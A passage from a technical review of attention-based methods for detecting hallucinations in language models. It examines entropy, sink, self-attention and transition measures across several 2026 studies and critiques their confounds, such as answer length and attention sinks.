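| Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to find hallucinations | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The entropies help, but the detector gets most of its performance on data-to-text and summaries without them. With unscaled weights, they add at most 2.2 points on those two tasks. The detector's large lead over Lookback Lens is not good evidence for the features, because the detector was a transformer with heavily tuned settings and Lookback Lens used only a logistic regression.

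The unscaled version missed different types of error depending on the task. In question answering, it caught 74 percent of the tokens that RAGTruth labels as evident baseless information, but only 4 percent of those labeled as evident conflict with the source. It would probably miss an error like the ultrasound one, which recombines numbers from the passage. In data-to-text writing, the pattern reversed, with recall of 65 percent for evident conflict and 51 percent for evident baseless information.

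### A high score from the first layer

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses attention entropy to detect hallucination without any training. The method computes the entropy of each head's attention weights at the last token of the answer, then averages over the heads of one layer. Higher entropy counts as evidence of hallucination.

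On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a supporting passage, first-layer entropy reached an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B. It did not generalise to datasets without a passage. There, the best of the three layers tested was never the first, and its AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, 0.58 to 0.69 on the claims in FEVER, and 0.64 to 0.77 on a synthetic set of true and false facts.

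Aiersilan concludes that attention settles on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. This would fit the certainty assumption well, but there is reason to doubt it, because first-layer attention is computed before any token has combined information with another. The last token's query depends only on its identity and position, and the same is true of each passage token's key. First-layer attention can therefore respond to a word that appears in both the answer and the passage, but it cannot reflect whether the passage supports the claim.

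The test answers also come from the benchmark, not the model. In HaluEval-QA, correct answers are often short phrases, while the hallucinated ones, which a GPT model wrote, are often full sentences. Many wrong answers therefore end in a full stop and many right ones end in a name from the passage, and this difference alone could let first-layer entropy separate them. Chuang and colleagues avoided HaluEval for a similar reason. A baseline that only checks whether the last answer token occurs in the passage would help show whether this difference explains the result. Until someone runs it, 0.941 is weak evidence that entropy detects missing support in answers the model writes itself.

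### Entropy as a predictor of wrong answers

Most of the recent tests evaluate whether the final answer is correct, not whether a supplied text supports it, but they still show what concentration measures can detect.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, averages each head's divergence from uniform over the answer tokens and trains a logistic regression on the averages. The penalty on its coefficients pushes most of them to zero. With three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.77 to 0.95 on the maths problems of GSM8K, and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. HotpotQA is the only one of the four that supplies passages.

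Some of this signal is present before the model begins its answer. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, divergence over the prompt tokens alone gave 0.767, compared with 0.871 over the answer tokens, so the probe must partly be detecting hard questions.

Answer length is another possible source. Van Dijk tested several simple features separately and judged them close to chance or weakly reversed. But answer length had an AUROC of 0.36 for correctness, which a probe can turn into 0.64 by treating longer answers as more likely to be wrong. The formula for divergence contains the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, and TriviaQA prompts are short, so a few extra answer tokens change the divergence noticeably. The probe beats 0.64 by a wide margin, so length cannot explain the whole result.

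van Dijk also reports that the signal concentrates on names, because named entities make up about 73 percent of the words with the most extreme divergence. That sounds impressive until one looks at the base rate: 961 of the 1,445 words in the sample, or 67 percent, were named entities to begin with.

*HeadEntropy*, a method from Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, has a theory behind it. If s is the list of scores that go into the softmax and p the list of weights that come out, the matrix of derivatives of p with respect to s is

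J = diag(p) − p pᵀ

The sum of its diagonal entries, or trace, measures how easily a change in the scores would change the weights. The diagonal entries are p_j − p_j², so

trace(J) = 1 − Σ p_j² = 1 − 1 / (effective support)

The trace is 0.47 for the peaked row above and 0.875 for the flat one. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that further training would barely change a sharp head but could still reshape a diffuse one. They infer that diffuse heads signal an answer with little grounding in the training data. To check this, they measured the trace on 1,000 TriviaQA questions at five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. When the model had learned an answer between two checkpoints, the trace for that question fell relative to other questions. The difference is statistically clear but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it gives the theory only modest support.

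As a detector, the average trace over all heads reached a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets without any training. The best competing method that needed no training scored 0.685. The trace scored lowest on the two tasks closest to contextual hallucination, with 0.668 on HotpotQA, where the passages contain the answer, and 0.632 on FEVER, where the model checks claims against evidence. Its highest score was 0.879 on MATH, a set of maths problems.

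Answer length may partly explain the MATH score. Ostmeier and colleagues removed answers that hit the 768-token limit from the training data but kept them in the evaluation data. These truncated answers are long and usually wrong, and attention tends to spread out as the visible text grows. The mean lookback ratio scored 0.376 on MATH, meaning that it was higher for wrong answers. If the ratio reflected grounding, it would be lower for wrong answers, but in heads with a strong sink, the greater length of wrong answers would raise it.

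A third approach is to measure how entropy varies across layers. In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) average the entropy over the heads of each layer and then take the standard deviation of the layer averages. If four layers have average entropies of 2, 2, 2 and 2, the dispersion is 0. If they have 1, 3, 1 and 3, the mean is still 2 but the dispersion is 1. They call this "temporal" dispersion, although it compares layers at a single step. They hypothesize that sound reasoning keeps attention steady across layers.

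Two logistic regressions were trained to predict wrong answers to maths problems, one on attention features and the other on output features, such as the entropy of the next-word probabilities. The table gives AUROC for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Dataset | Model | Output features | Attention features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500 | 1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
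| MATH-500 | 3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The largest gain is based on only 254 problems and comes mostly from a weak baseline, since the attention features did slightly worse on the larger model than on the smaller one. The comparison also does not isolate dispersion, because the attention features include mean and maximum entropy and a confidence score. The very small p-values deserve little weight because they come from 50 overlapping splits of the same data, which are not independent observations.

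### Does entropy rise or fall?

The certainty assumption predicts higher entropy in hallucinated text. Ogasa and Arase start from a nearly opposite idea that is also plausible, that a hallucinated token attends to a biased, narrow set of tokens and misses something important.

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs: Tracing the Topological Signatures of Impaired Context Sharing*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) compared attention in hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. Four models answered questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open without supporting documents, and GPT-4 labelled the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, hallucinated answers had higher entropy, with significant differences in most heads. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, entropy hardly differed, but tokens in hallucinated answers attended more to themselves. In Llama and Mistral, self-attention was mostly slightly lower in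 hallucinated answers.

Jalilifard and colleagues compute entropy over a head's whole attention matrix. Because every row sums to one, the entropy of an n-token matrix is the average row entropy plus ln n, so it rises with length even if the average row entropy stays the same. They describe their features as independent of response length, but this one isn't. They acknowledge that they cannot separate impaired use of context from attention sinks or lack of knowledge. Sinks are a serious problem for any claim about whether hallucination raises or lowers entropy. If the sink's share in the example above fell from 0.72 to 0.60 and the rest stayed evenly spread, entropy would rise from 1.14 to 1.45 nats without any change in how the head treats the evidence.

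| Study | Measure | Difference in wrong or hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Average trace over all heads | Higher on average in all five datasets, but a weak signal in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Aiersilan | Average first-layer entropy of the last token | Higher on HaluEval-QA, no reliable difference elsewhere |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Entropy of each head's matrix | Higher in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, almost none in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B |
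| More and Pawar | Mean and maximum entropy over a solution | High maximum predicts failure, and the mean has the opposite sign |
| van Dijk | Divergence from uniform | Extreme concentration more common, with average differences that vary by head |

The last row seems to contradict the first, since high divergence means low entropy. But van Dijk is describing the most extreme values, and a wrong answer could have more scattered attention in most heads along with a few sharper peaks. Length can also raise both measures. A correct answer with 40 visible tokens and an entropy of 2.00 nats has a divergence from uniform of 1.69 nats. A wrong answer with 50 visible tokens and an entropy of 2.10 nats has a divergence of 1.81 nats, so it is higher on both measures.

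Differences between heads also explain some of the confusion. Suppose that entropy rises from 1.0 on supported text to 1.5 on hallucinated text in one head, and falls from 3.0 to 2.5 in another. The average is 2.0 for both kinds of text, so a detector based on the average cannot distinguish them. A probe that subtracts the second head's entropy from the first's gets −2.0 for supported text and −1.0 for hallucinated text, which separates the two.

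Ostmeier and colleagues' results suggest that such cancellation is common. A probe with a separate coefficient for each head beat the plain average by 0.141 AUROC when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. The advantage shrank to 0.001 on a different dataset, so much of what the probe learned about individual heads was specific to the training data. Van Dijk similarly found that no head was selected on all four datasets and no layer-and-head position was selected in all three models. The information is also spread over many heads, since removing the 50 most influential ones on TriviaQA did not lower the AUROC.

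The average difference in a feature between hallucinated and other answers can be a poor guide to its usefulness. In Phi-4, average entropy barely differs between the two, yet adding entropy to the other features of Jalilifard and colleagues raised AUROC by 1.2 to 1.7 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the clearest differences, the gain was 0.4 to 1.2 points. The other features may already have captured most of the useful information in Llama's entropy, while in Phi-4 the probe could combine heads that look uninformative individually. A fixed threshold on average entropy would be nearly useless for Phi-4, and an effective probe would need labelled answers from that model.

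## Transition patterns: links between tokens and shifts between steps

Some detectors measure links between particular tokens, or how attention shifts as the response grows. The usual term for these statistics, "transition patterns", is loose. Qi and colleagues use it for attention from the response back to the source, which the lookback ratio already measures. Other researchers measure a fixed link, such as the weight each token gives to the token before it, or look for tokens that attract attention from many later ones. Only the few who compare each row of weights with the previous row measure a transition in the ordinary sense.

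### Attention to the previous token

When asked what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned a falcon, but the right answer is gloves and a dagger. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that one head in layer 29 gave a fairly high attention weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. The paper found similar drops in other models and in summaries and translations.

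Only a few heads show this pattern. When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged over all the heads in a layer, most of the difference between correct and incorrect answers disappeared. Weights on the token two steps back differed less than weights on the token immediately before, and weights further back hardly differed at all.

Their detector is RAUQ, the method that Hajji and colleagues adapted to measure attention to the input. It works in four steps:

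1. In each layer, average every head's weight on the previous token over the response, and keep the head with the highest average.
2. Compute each response token's confidence with the recurrence given earlier, c_i = α p_i + (1 − α) a_i c_(i−1), using the chosen head's weight on the previous token as a_i. The first token's confidence is its probability.
3. Take the average of −ln c_i over the response as the layer's uncertainty.
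4. Take the highest uncertainty among the layers in the middle third of the model.

Step 2 uses a recurrence because a model can be very confident about a token that follows from an earlier mistake. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9 and α is 0.2. In the first row below, the weight on the previous token stays at 0.7. In the second, it drops to 0.1 at the third token and then recovers.

| Confidence at token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
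|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady attention | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Drop at the third token | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The drop lowers the confidence of the third token and of the tokens after it, although the output probabilities never change. But confidence also falls when attention is steady, levelling off at 0.41, so longer answers look less certain even without a drop. A 50-token answer with perfectly steady attention has an uncertainty of 0.85, slightly higher than the 0.83 of the five-token answer with the drop. Averaging over tokens does not remove this effect of length.

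It matters much less when α is 0.9, the setting for instruction-tuned models, but so does attention. The same drop would then lower the third token's confidence only from 0.87 to 0.82.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measure performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones. A perfect ordering of the answers scores 1 and a random one about 0. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over twelve datasets. Across four base models, it was the best or second-best method on average for question answering, summarization and translation.

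Attention alone does not account for most of this performance. The closest attention-only variant in their tests, which uses the same choice of heads but leaves out token probabilities and the recurrence, averaged 0.144. They also measured the drop directly, by comparing each weight with the head's recent average, but this did not consistently help. So the level of the weight is useful, but the sudden fall seen in the falcon example adds little.

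This statistic can also conflict with the attention mass assumption. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so when a head puts more attention on the passage to retrieve the right word, less is left for the previous token. In such a head, a drop could indicate good grounding. The falcon question came with no passage, so this conflict could not arise there. RAUQ had one of its lowest scores, 0.265, on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about supplied passages, but it scored 0.370 to 0.464 on the three summarization datasets. These scores measure agreement with a reference answer, and a response can differ from the reference without going beyond the source.

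### Attention of a token to itself

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, use an even simpler link, the weight that each token gives to itself. Their attention score is the log-determinant of a head's attention matrix, divided by the number of tokens and averaged over heads. The determinant of a large matrix is usually expensive to compute, but an attention matrix is lower triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is just the product of its diagonal entries. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the logarithms of the self-attention weights:

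ln det A = Σ ln p_ii

The diagonal of the "rainy season" matrix is 1.00, 0.60, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.03. The logarithms are 0, −0.51, −1.20, −0.92 and −3.51, which add up to −6.14, or −1.23 per token. More than half of the total comes from "rain", because the logarithm of a small weight is a large negative number. The score would not change if the 0.59 that "rain" places on "rainy" went to "a" instead, so it does not show which part of the context the model used.

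Lower scores are supposed to indicate hallucination. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) points out that attention sinks also lower the score, since a token that attends heavily to a sink has less weight left for itself. Text length affects the score too. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens, the score falls from −3.64 at 100 tokens to −5.91 at 1,000.

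Long documents also cause a problem because the original score averages over both the prompt and the response. With 900 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, nine tenths of the terms come from the prompt. Under the causal mask, these terms are the same for every response to that prompt, so they cannot help distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

Vazhentsev and colleagues confirmed that this matters in experiments on twelve datasets. The original score had a mean PRR of 0.069. Restricting it to response tokens raised the mean to 0.101, and choosing one head per layer, as in RAUQ, raised it to 0.144. Training labels help more. When Binkowski and colleagues gave a logistic regression a separate log-determinant for each head, AUROC rose from 0.64–0.77 to 0.72–0.86, depending on the model and dataset. As with entropy, averaging over heads seems to discard much of the information.

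### Tokens that attract attention from everywhere

Binkowski and colleagues use attention sinks, described earlier as distorting mass and entropy, to detect hallucination. Their detector, SinkProbe, uses the columns of the attention matrix to give each token a sink score, which is the average weight the token receives from itself and all later tokens. It then sorts the scores within each head, keeps the k largest, and feeds those from all heads to a logistic regression.

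In the "rainy season" matrix, the column for "rainy" adds up to 1.89 over four rows, so its average is 0.47. The averages for "a", "season", "expect" and "rain" are 0.36, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.03. With k = 2, the probe's inputs are 0.47 and 0.36. The highest score belongs to the word with the evidence, but sorting has removed the positions, so the probe cannot distinguish it from a start marker's score.

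Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, but usually by a small margin. On SQuADv2, whose questions come with a passage, its AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.798. It beat the best other method by 0.004 to 0.011 on three models and trailed it by 0.016 on the fourth, while scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between cross-validation folds. A language model labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so these results, too, are more about whether answers are correct than whether a source supports them.

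The probe needs few of its inputs, keeping only 1 to 4 percent of the sink scores under a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero. The strongest sink in a head is nearly always in the prompt, typically the start token. Performance improved markedly as k rose from 2 to 5, which adds weaker sinks that more often lie in the response, especially on maths problems.

Some of these weaker sinks may be artefacts of the averaging. The score of a token near the end of the response averages over very few tokens, and the last token's score is just its attention to itself. If that weight is 0.4, the token can enter a head's top five even though no later token attends to it. The values of the features also depend on sequence length, although Binkowski and colleagues describe the features as independent of it; only the number of features is fixed. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token's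 sink score is 0.052 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.007 in a text of 1,000.

Binkowski and colleagues suggest that sinks are related to hallucination because strong sinks accompany a shift from using the input to relying on what the model learned in training. They also note that a sink's effect depends on the length of its value vector. A start token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.6. The heads' outputs differed most in size between hallucinated and other answers in the middle layers, where the probe's coefficients were also large, though the match was not perfect in every layer. This is a correlation, and nobody has shown that weakening these sinks would prevent hallucinations.

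### Sinks as a sign that copying has stopped

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) gives sinks a more specific meaning by looking only at induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If the passage contains "John Smith" and the response has just reached "John", the head attends to "Smith" in the passage, which helps the model copy the name.

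Kuleshova and colleagues find these heads by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. At each token of the second copy, they measure each head's attention weight on the token that followed it in the first copy. The average of these weights is the head's induction score, and they typically keep the five highest-scoring heads.

An induction head with nothing to copy tends to attend to a sink token. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore compute each head's sink rate on the real response, defined as the largest average attention weight that any single token receives from the response tokens. They search over all positions because some heads use brackets or punctuation marks as sinks. In four settings, hallucinated responses had higher sink rates than supported ones, and the average sink rate of five induction heads distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73.

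INTRYGUE multiplies the sink rate by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. For long responses, it uses the lowest sink rate among the chosen heads and the highest entropy among the response tokens. If the highest entropy is 2.0 nats, a sink rate of 0.8 gives a score of 1.6 and a sink rate of 0.2 gives 0.4. The same uncertainty therefore produces a lower score when the model seems to be copying from the context.

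Entropy is discounted in this way because induction heads have two opposing effects on the model's certainty. When Kuleshova and colleagues disabled the top five induction heads on correct CoQA answers, the model became less certain and gave those answers a lower probability. Disabling five random heads had a smaller effect. But disabling the induction heads also reduced the activity of entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward layer that flatten the output probabilities. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that copying by induction heads activates neurons that make correct answers look uncertain.

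Their own experiment limits this argument. Entropy rose when they disabled the induction heads, so on balance these heads lower it. Entropy neurons may weaken a useful signal, but they don't reverse it. The gate could still help simply because the sink rate adds separate information about whether the model is copying.

The table shows AUROC on RAGTruth, averaged over five runs, for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. RAGTruth is useful here because its labels concern whether the source supports the generated text.

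| Detector | Questions, 7B | Questions, 13B | Summaries, 7B | Summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score of LLM-Check | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| RAUQ | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Highest output entropy | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The attention score of LLM-Check performs at chance, as expected if the prompt dominates it. RAUQ does little better, and it is also at chance on summaries. Links between neighbouring response tokens seem to be weak evidence of whether a document supports the response. Gating clearly improves on entropy for questions, but no detector in the table exceeds 0.60 on summaries. The standard deviations range from 0.01 to 0.10, so small differences mean little.

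On CoQA, where answers are short, Kuleshova and colleagues use averages in place of the minimum and maximum. The gated score beat plain average entropy by 0.05 on Llama-2-7B, but the two were within 0.01 of each other on the other five models. Many CoQA answers are "yes" or "no", which the model cannot simply copy.

Copying does not guarantee accuracy either. If induction heads helped copy the numbers in the ultrasound error, their sink rates would have been low, and INTRYGUE would have lowered the hallucination's score.

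### How far attention moves between steps

The detectors above use fixed links or totals over many rows. Measuring shifts requires comparing the attention at one step with the attention at the next. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, do this for the cross-attention of a German-to-English translation model that, like BART, has an encoder and a decoder.

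Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which treats attention as a pile of earth that has to move from one arrangement to another. The distance is the smallest total of weight multiplied by distance travelled. For positions in a line it is easy to compute:

W(p, q) = Σ_k |P_k − Q_k|

Here P_k and Q_k are the running totals of the two rows up to position k. Suppose one row gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three source tokens, and the next row gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The running totals are 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the first row and 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for the second. They differ by 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so the distance is 1.2, which corresponds to 0.6 of the attention moving two positions. Both rows have the same entropy, so comparing their entropies would not reveal the change.

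The data contain 3,414 translations with human labels. The average distance between successive attention rows was 0.124 in 2,882 correct translations and 0.082 in 324 hallucinated ones. The size of these distances implies that source positions run from 0 to 1 regardless of sentence length, so attention in a correct translation moves by about an eighth of the source sentence at each step, on average.

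Onyshchuk and colleagues describe two phases in normal translation. For roughly the first quarter of the output, attention moves quickly around the source and is not very concentrated. After that, it moves less and becomes more concentrated. Hallucinated translations lack the first phase, and their attention is concentrated from the first step. If this pattern is reliable for individual sentences, a detector could flag a hallucination before the translation is complete, but the evidence consists of averages over many sentences.

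They give no AUROC for the step-to-step distance. Their best detector for severe hallucinations is a related measure called routing consistency. It takes the source position that gets the most attention at each step and computes the entropy of these positions over the whole translation. If the same position gets the most attention at every step, the entropy is zero. In layer 2, counting from 0, the average for correct translations was 1.77 nats, equivalent to about six positions that appear equally often. The table compares routing consistency with two detectors based on the Wasserstein distance. One measures the distance of each row from uniform attention, and the other compares the average row with those of known correct translations.

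| Detector | Fully detached from source | Strongly unsupported | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing consistency | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| Distance from even attention | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Distance from correct translations | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |

A translation unrelated to its source is easy to detect because the decoder keeps attending to the same place. Routing consistency works much less well when only part of a translation is based on the source and the rest is made up, and it detects repetitions no better than chance. Most contextual hallucinations in answers and summaries are more like these partly invented translations, because a model that adds "December" to an otherwise faithful answer still draws on the passage.

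Routing consistency also depends on length, since a three-word translation can have at most three winning positions. Although it succeeds on detached translations, it does not measure movement. The winning-position sequences (1, 1, 5, 5) and (5, 1, 5, 1) have the same entropy, but attention moves once in the first and three times in the second.

### Backward jumps in speech recognition

Speech recognition allows a stricter test, because the direction in which attention moves is predictable. Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI, was trained on 30-second clips and often hallucinates on shorter ones. Live transcription systems usually prevent this by padding the audio, which wastes computation. *NPUsper* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the padding and stops the model when its attention jumps backwards.

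For each new word, the system averages the final decoder layer's cross-attention over its heads and subtracts the same average for the previous word. The difference has a positive peak where attention has increased most and a negative peak where it has decreased most. The system then compares the positions of the two peaks, which requires no threshold tuning. If the positive peak comes later in the audio than the negative peak, attention has moved forward and the system accepts the word as valid. If it comes earlier, the system treats the word as hallucinated and stops.

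Suppose the weights on four audio frames go from 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1. The difference is 0, −0.6, 0.6, 0, so the positive peak is in frame 3, after the negative peak in frame 2. The reverse change would trigger the rule.

The raw rule produces many false alarms, because attention for punctuation tokens has no clear place in the audio and word-fragment tokens are noisy. Lee and colleagues smooth the differences and skip both kinds of token. The table gives results for 250 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

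| Version | Hallucination rate | Undesired detections |
|---|---|---|
| No padding, no detector | 34.4% | – |
| Backward-shift rule | 4.4% | 75.7% |
| With smoothing and a median filter | 1.2% | 67.4% |
| Also skipping punctuation | 0% | 19.2% |
| Also skipping word fragments | 0% | 9.9% |

The drop in hallucinations is weak evidence by itself, because a system that always stopped after one word would rarely hallucinate. The last column is more informative, as it appears to show the share of detections that were mistaken, which falls to about one in ten. A mistaken stop does little harm in this system, because the remaining audio goes into the next round. With the same settings, the method also reduced the hallucination rate from 24.0 to 2.0 percent for Whisper small and from 36.4 to 6.8 percent for Whisper medium.

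### Attention that stays in one place

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) studies language models that accept audio as part of the prompt. In some heads, attention moves along the audio as the transcript grows, forming a diagonal line in the attention map. During hallucinations, the diagonal often breaks down and attention shifts back to the start of the audio.

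Their AudioConsistency feature is meant to capture this. It is the Pearson correlation between the attention weights on the audio at consecutive steps, averaged over the response. The correlation is close to 1 when attention stays in one place and much lower when a narrow peak moves on. The feature does not suit every head, because some heads attend to the start of the audio even when the transcript is correct.

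A logistic regression combines AudioConsistency with three other features per head: the share of attention on the audio relative to the response, the entropy of attention over the audio, and its entropy over the text prompt. Waldendorf and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. Chance on this measure is the share of hallucinated items, here about 0.03. On recordings of the European Parliament, the combination scored 0.69 for Voxtral-3B and 0.58 for Qwen-2-Audio. The best baseline, the average entropy of the output probabilities, scored 0.44 and 0.49, respectively.

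AudioConsistency adds little to the gain, since the share of attention on the audio alone scored 0.67 and 0.56. It is more useful when the detector can use only a few heads, where it performs well, but its performance levels off as more are added. The training labels, which an automatic rule assigned, are also incomplete. When Waldendorf and colleagues compared the rule with human labels, 98 percent of the outputs it flagged were hallucinations, but it found only 44 percent of all hallucinations.

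### Which order each measure keeps

A transition measure can depend on the order of the tokens in the source and on the order of the steps in the response. Shuffling can test for each kind of dependence. The table shows whether a measure would change after rearranging the source positions in the same way at every step, and whether it would change after reordering the steps.

| Measure | Changes if source positions are shuffled | Changes if steps are shuffled | What it keeps |
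|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | No | Yes | Links between neighbouring response tokens, and the order of their confidences |
| Attention score of LLM-Check | No | No | Each token's link to itself |
| SinkProbe | No | No | Whether many rows attend to the same token |
| INTRYGUE | No | No | The same, for heads that copy |
| Step-to-step distance | Yes | Yes | How far attention moves, but not in which direction |
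| Routing consistency | No | No | How often the same position wins |
| Backward-shift rule | Yes | Yes | The direction of movement, but not its distance |
| AudioConsistency | No | Yes | Whether successive rows are alike |

INTRYGUE does use token order to choose its heads, but only in the artificial repeated sequence. AudioConsistency's correlation compares the two rows position by position, regardless of which positions are neighbours. A narrow peak that moves from frame 10 to frame 11 therefore gives the same correlation as one that moves from frame 10 to frame 400, although the step-to-step distance is 1 frame in the first case and 390 in the second.

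The two measures that depend on source order come from speech and translation, where the source and the output run roughly in parallel. Words are spoken in the same order as they appear in the transcript, so attention should move forward through the audio when the transcript is correct. Translation follows source order less strictly. A German verb at the end of a clause may have to come early in the English sentence, so attention has to jump ahead and then back. But the translation still has to cover the whole source, so attention that stays in one place is suspicious.

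When a model answers from a passage, its attention often doesn't need to move forward through the text or cover all of it. Suppose a passage reads "The museum opened in 1932. Its architect was Anna Berg", and the question is who designed the museum and when it opened. A correct answer may begin with the architect and end with the year, so attention moves backwards. If the question is only about the year, attention should stay on "1932". The backward-shift rule would flag the longer answer, and a detector that requires attention to move across the source would flag the shorter one. In RAGTruth's data-to-text task, a good description can use the fields of the source in almost any order.

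Summaries fall in between. Many follow the article's order, but they skip most of it and may combine facts from distant paragraphs. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested a transport-based detector on news summaries and got a balanced accuracy of about 57 percent, where chance is 50 percent, even though they chose the threshold on the test data. They attribute the poor result to cases where the model attends to the right passage but misrepresents it.

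In models that use a single stack of layers for prompt and response, a head with a strong sink gives the start token the most attention at nearly every step, so its routing consistency would look like that of a detached translation even when the answer is correct. The sink would also shrink the step-to-step distance, since a head that keeps 0.72 of its attention on the start token can move only the other 0.28. A fair test on passages would have to remove the sinks and train a probe to learn, for each head separately, which kind of movement accompanies supported text.

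## What is lost when attention is reduced to a sum or an entropy

Attention mass and attention entropy depend on how large the weights are, but not on which context tokens receive them. Qi and colleagues argue that a detector built on these measures misses part of the structure of attention. They are right about the mathematics, but that doesn't establish whether the missing structure helps to detect hallucinations.

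### Why order makes no difference

Let p_1 to p_N be a head's weights on the N context tokens, and let π be any reordering of the positions. For any function f,

Σ f(p_π(j)) = Σ f(p_j)

max p_π(j) = max p_j

because sums and maxima do not depend on the order of their terms. The common statistics use only these two operations:

- mass: M = Σ p_j
- effective support: M² / Σ p_j²
- variance: Σ p_j² / N − (M/N)²
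- entropy of the weights, rescaled to sum to one: ln M − (Σ p_j ln p_j) / M
- maximum weight: max p_j

All five are therefore permutation-invariant over context positions, meaning that their values stay the same if the weights are rearranged among those positions after the model has computed them. Shuffling the words of the document and rerunning the model, however, would change the weights themselves.

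Volodichev and colleagues prove that FlashAttention, a standard way of computing attention block by block without storing the whole matrix, can also accumulate sums of weights multiplied by a function of position in the same pass. One such sum gives the average position that a head attends to, Σ j p_j / M, which depends on order. This average would take about as much compute as entropy, so compute does not explain why order is left out.

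### Two rows with the same mass and entropy

Suppose the context is the caption "Museum of Art in Oslo by Berg." and two heads each give it 0.6 of their attention.

| Row | Museum | of | Art | in | Oslo | by | Berg | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both rows have an entropy of 1.33 nats after rescaling, an effective support of 3.6 and a maximum weight of 0.2. These eight weights can be arranged in 420 distinct ways, all of which give the same values.

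Roughness does distinguish the two rows. It is the sum of squared differences between adjacent weights:

R = Σ (p_(j+1) − p_j)²

Row A has four differences of size 0.1, so its roughness is 0.04. In row B every weight differs from its neighbour, and the roughness is 0.16.

Row A might come from a head that attends to one phrase, and row B from a head that attends to scattered tokens. Row B puts all its weight on "Museum", "Art", "Oslo" and "Berg" and none on the function words. That could be a good way to process a caption, yet row B is the more suspicious of the two under the coherence assumption of Qi and colleagues.

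Roughness also doesn't show whether a head attends to the right phrase. Moving all of row A's weights one token to the right leaves its roughness at 0.04. Because roughness depends only on how the weights of adjacent tokens differ, it is the same whether one token or a hundred separates isolated weights.

Researchers in image processing have met the same problem. Larkin (2016), in *Reflections on Shannon Information*, points out that the usual entropy of a signal can be the same for random noise and a smooth ramp. As one remedy, Larkin discusses taking the entropy of the differences between neighbouring values, which gives 1.08 nats for row A and 1.35 for row B. *Computing spatial information from Fourier coefficient distributions* (2009) uses a stricter comparison between an image of a flower, the same pixels sorted by brightness, and the same pixels in random order.

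### How much of roughness depends on order

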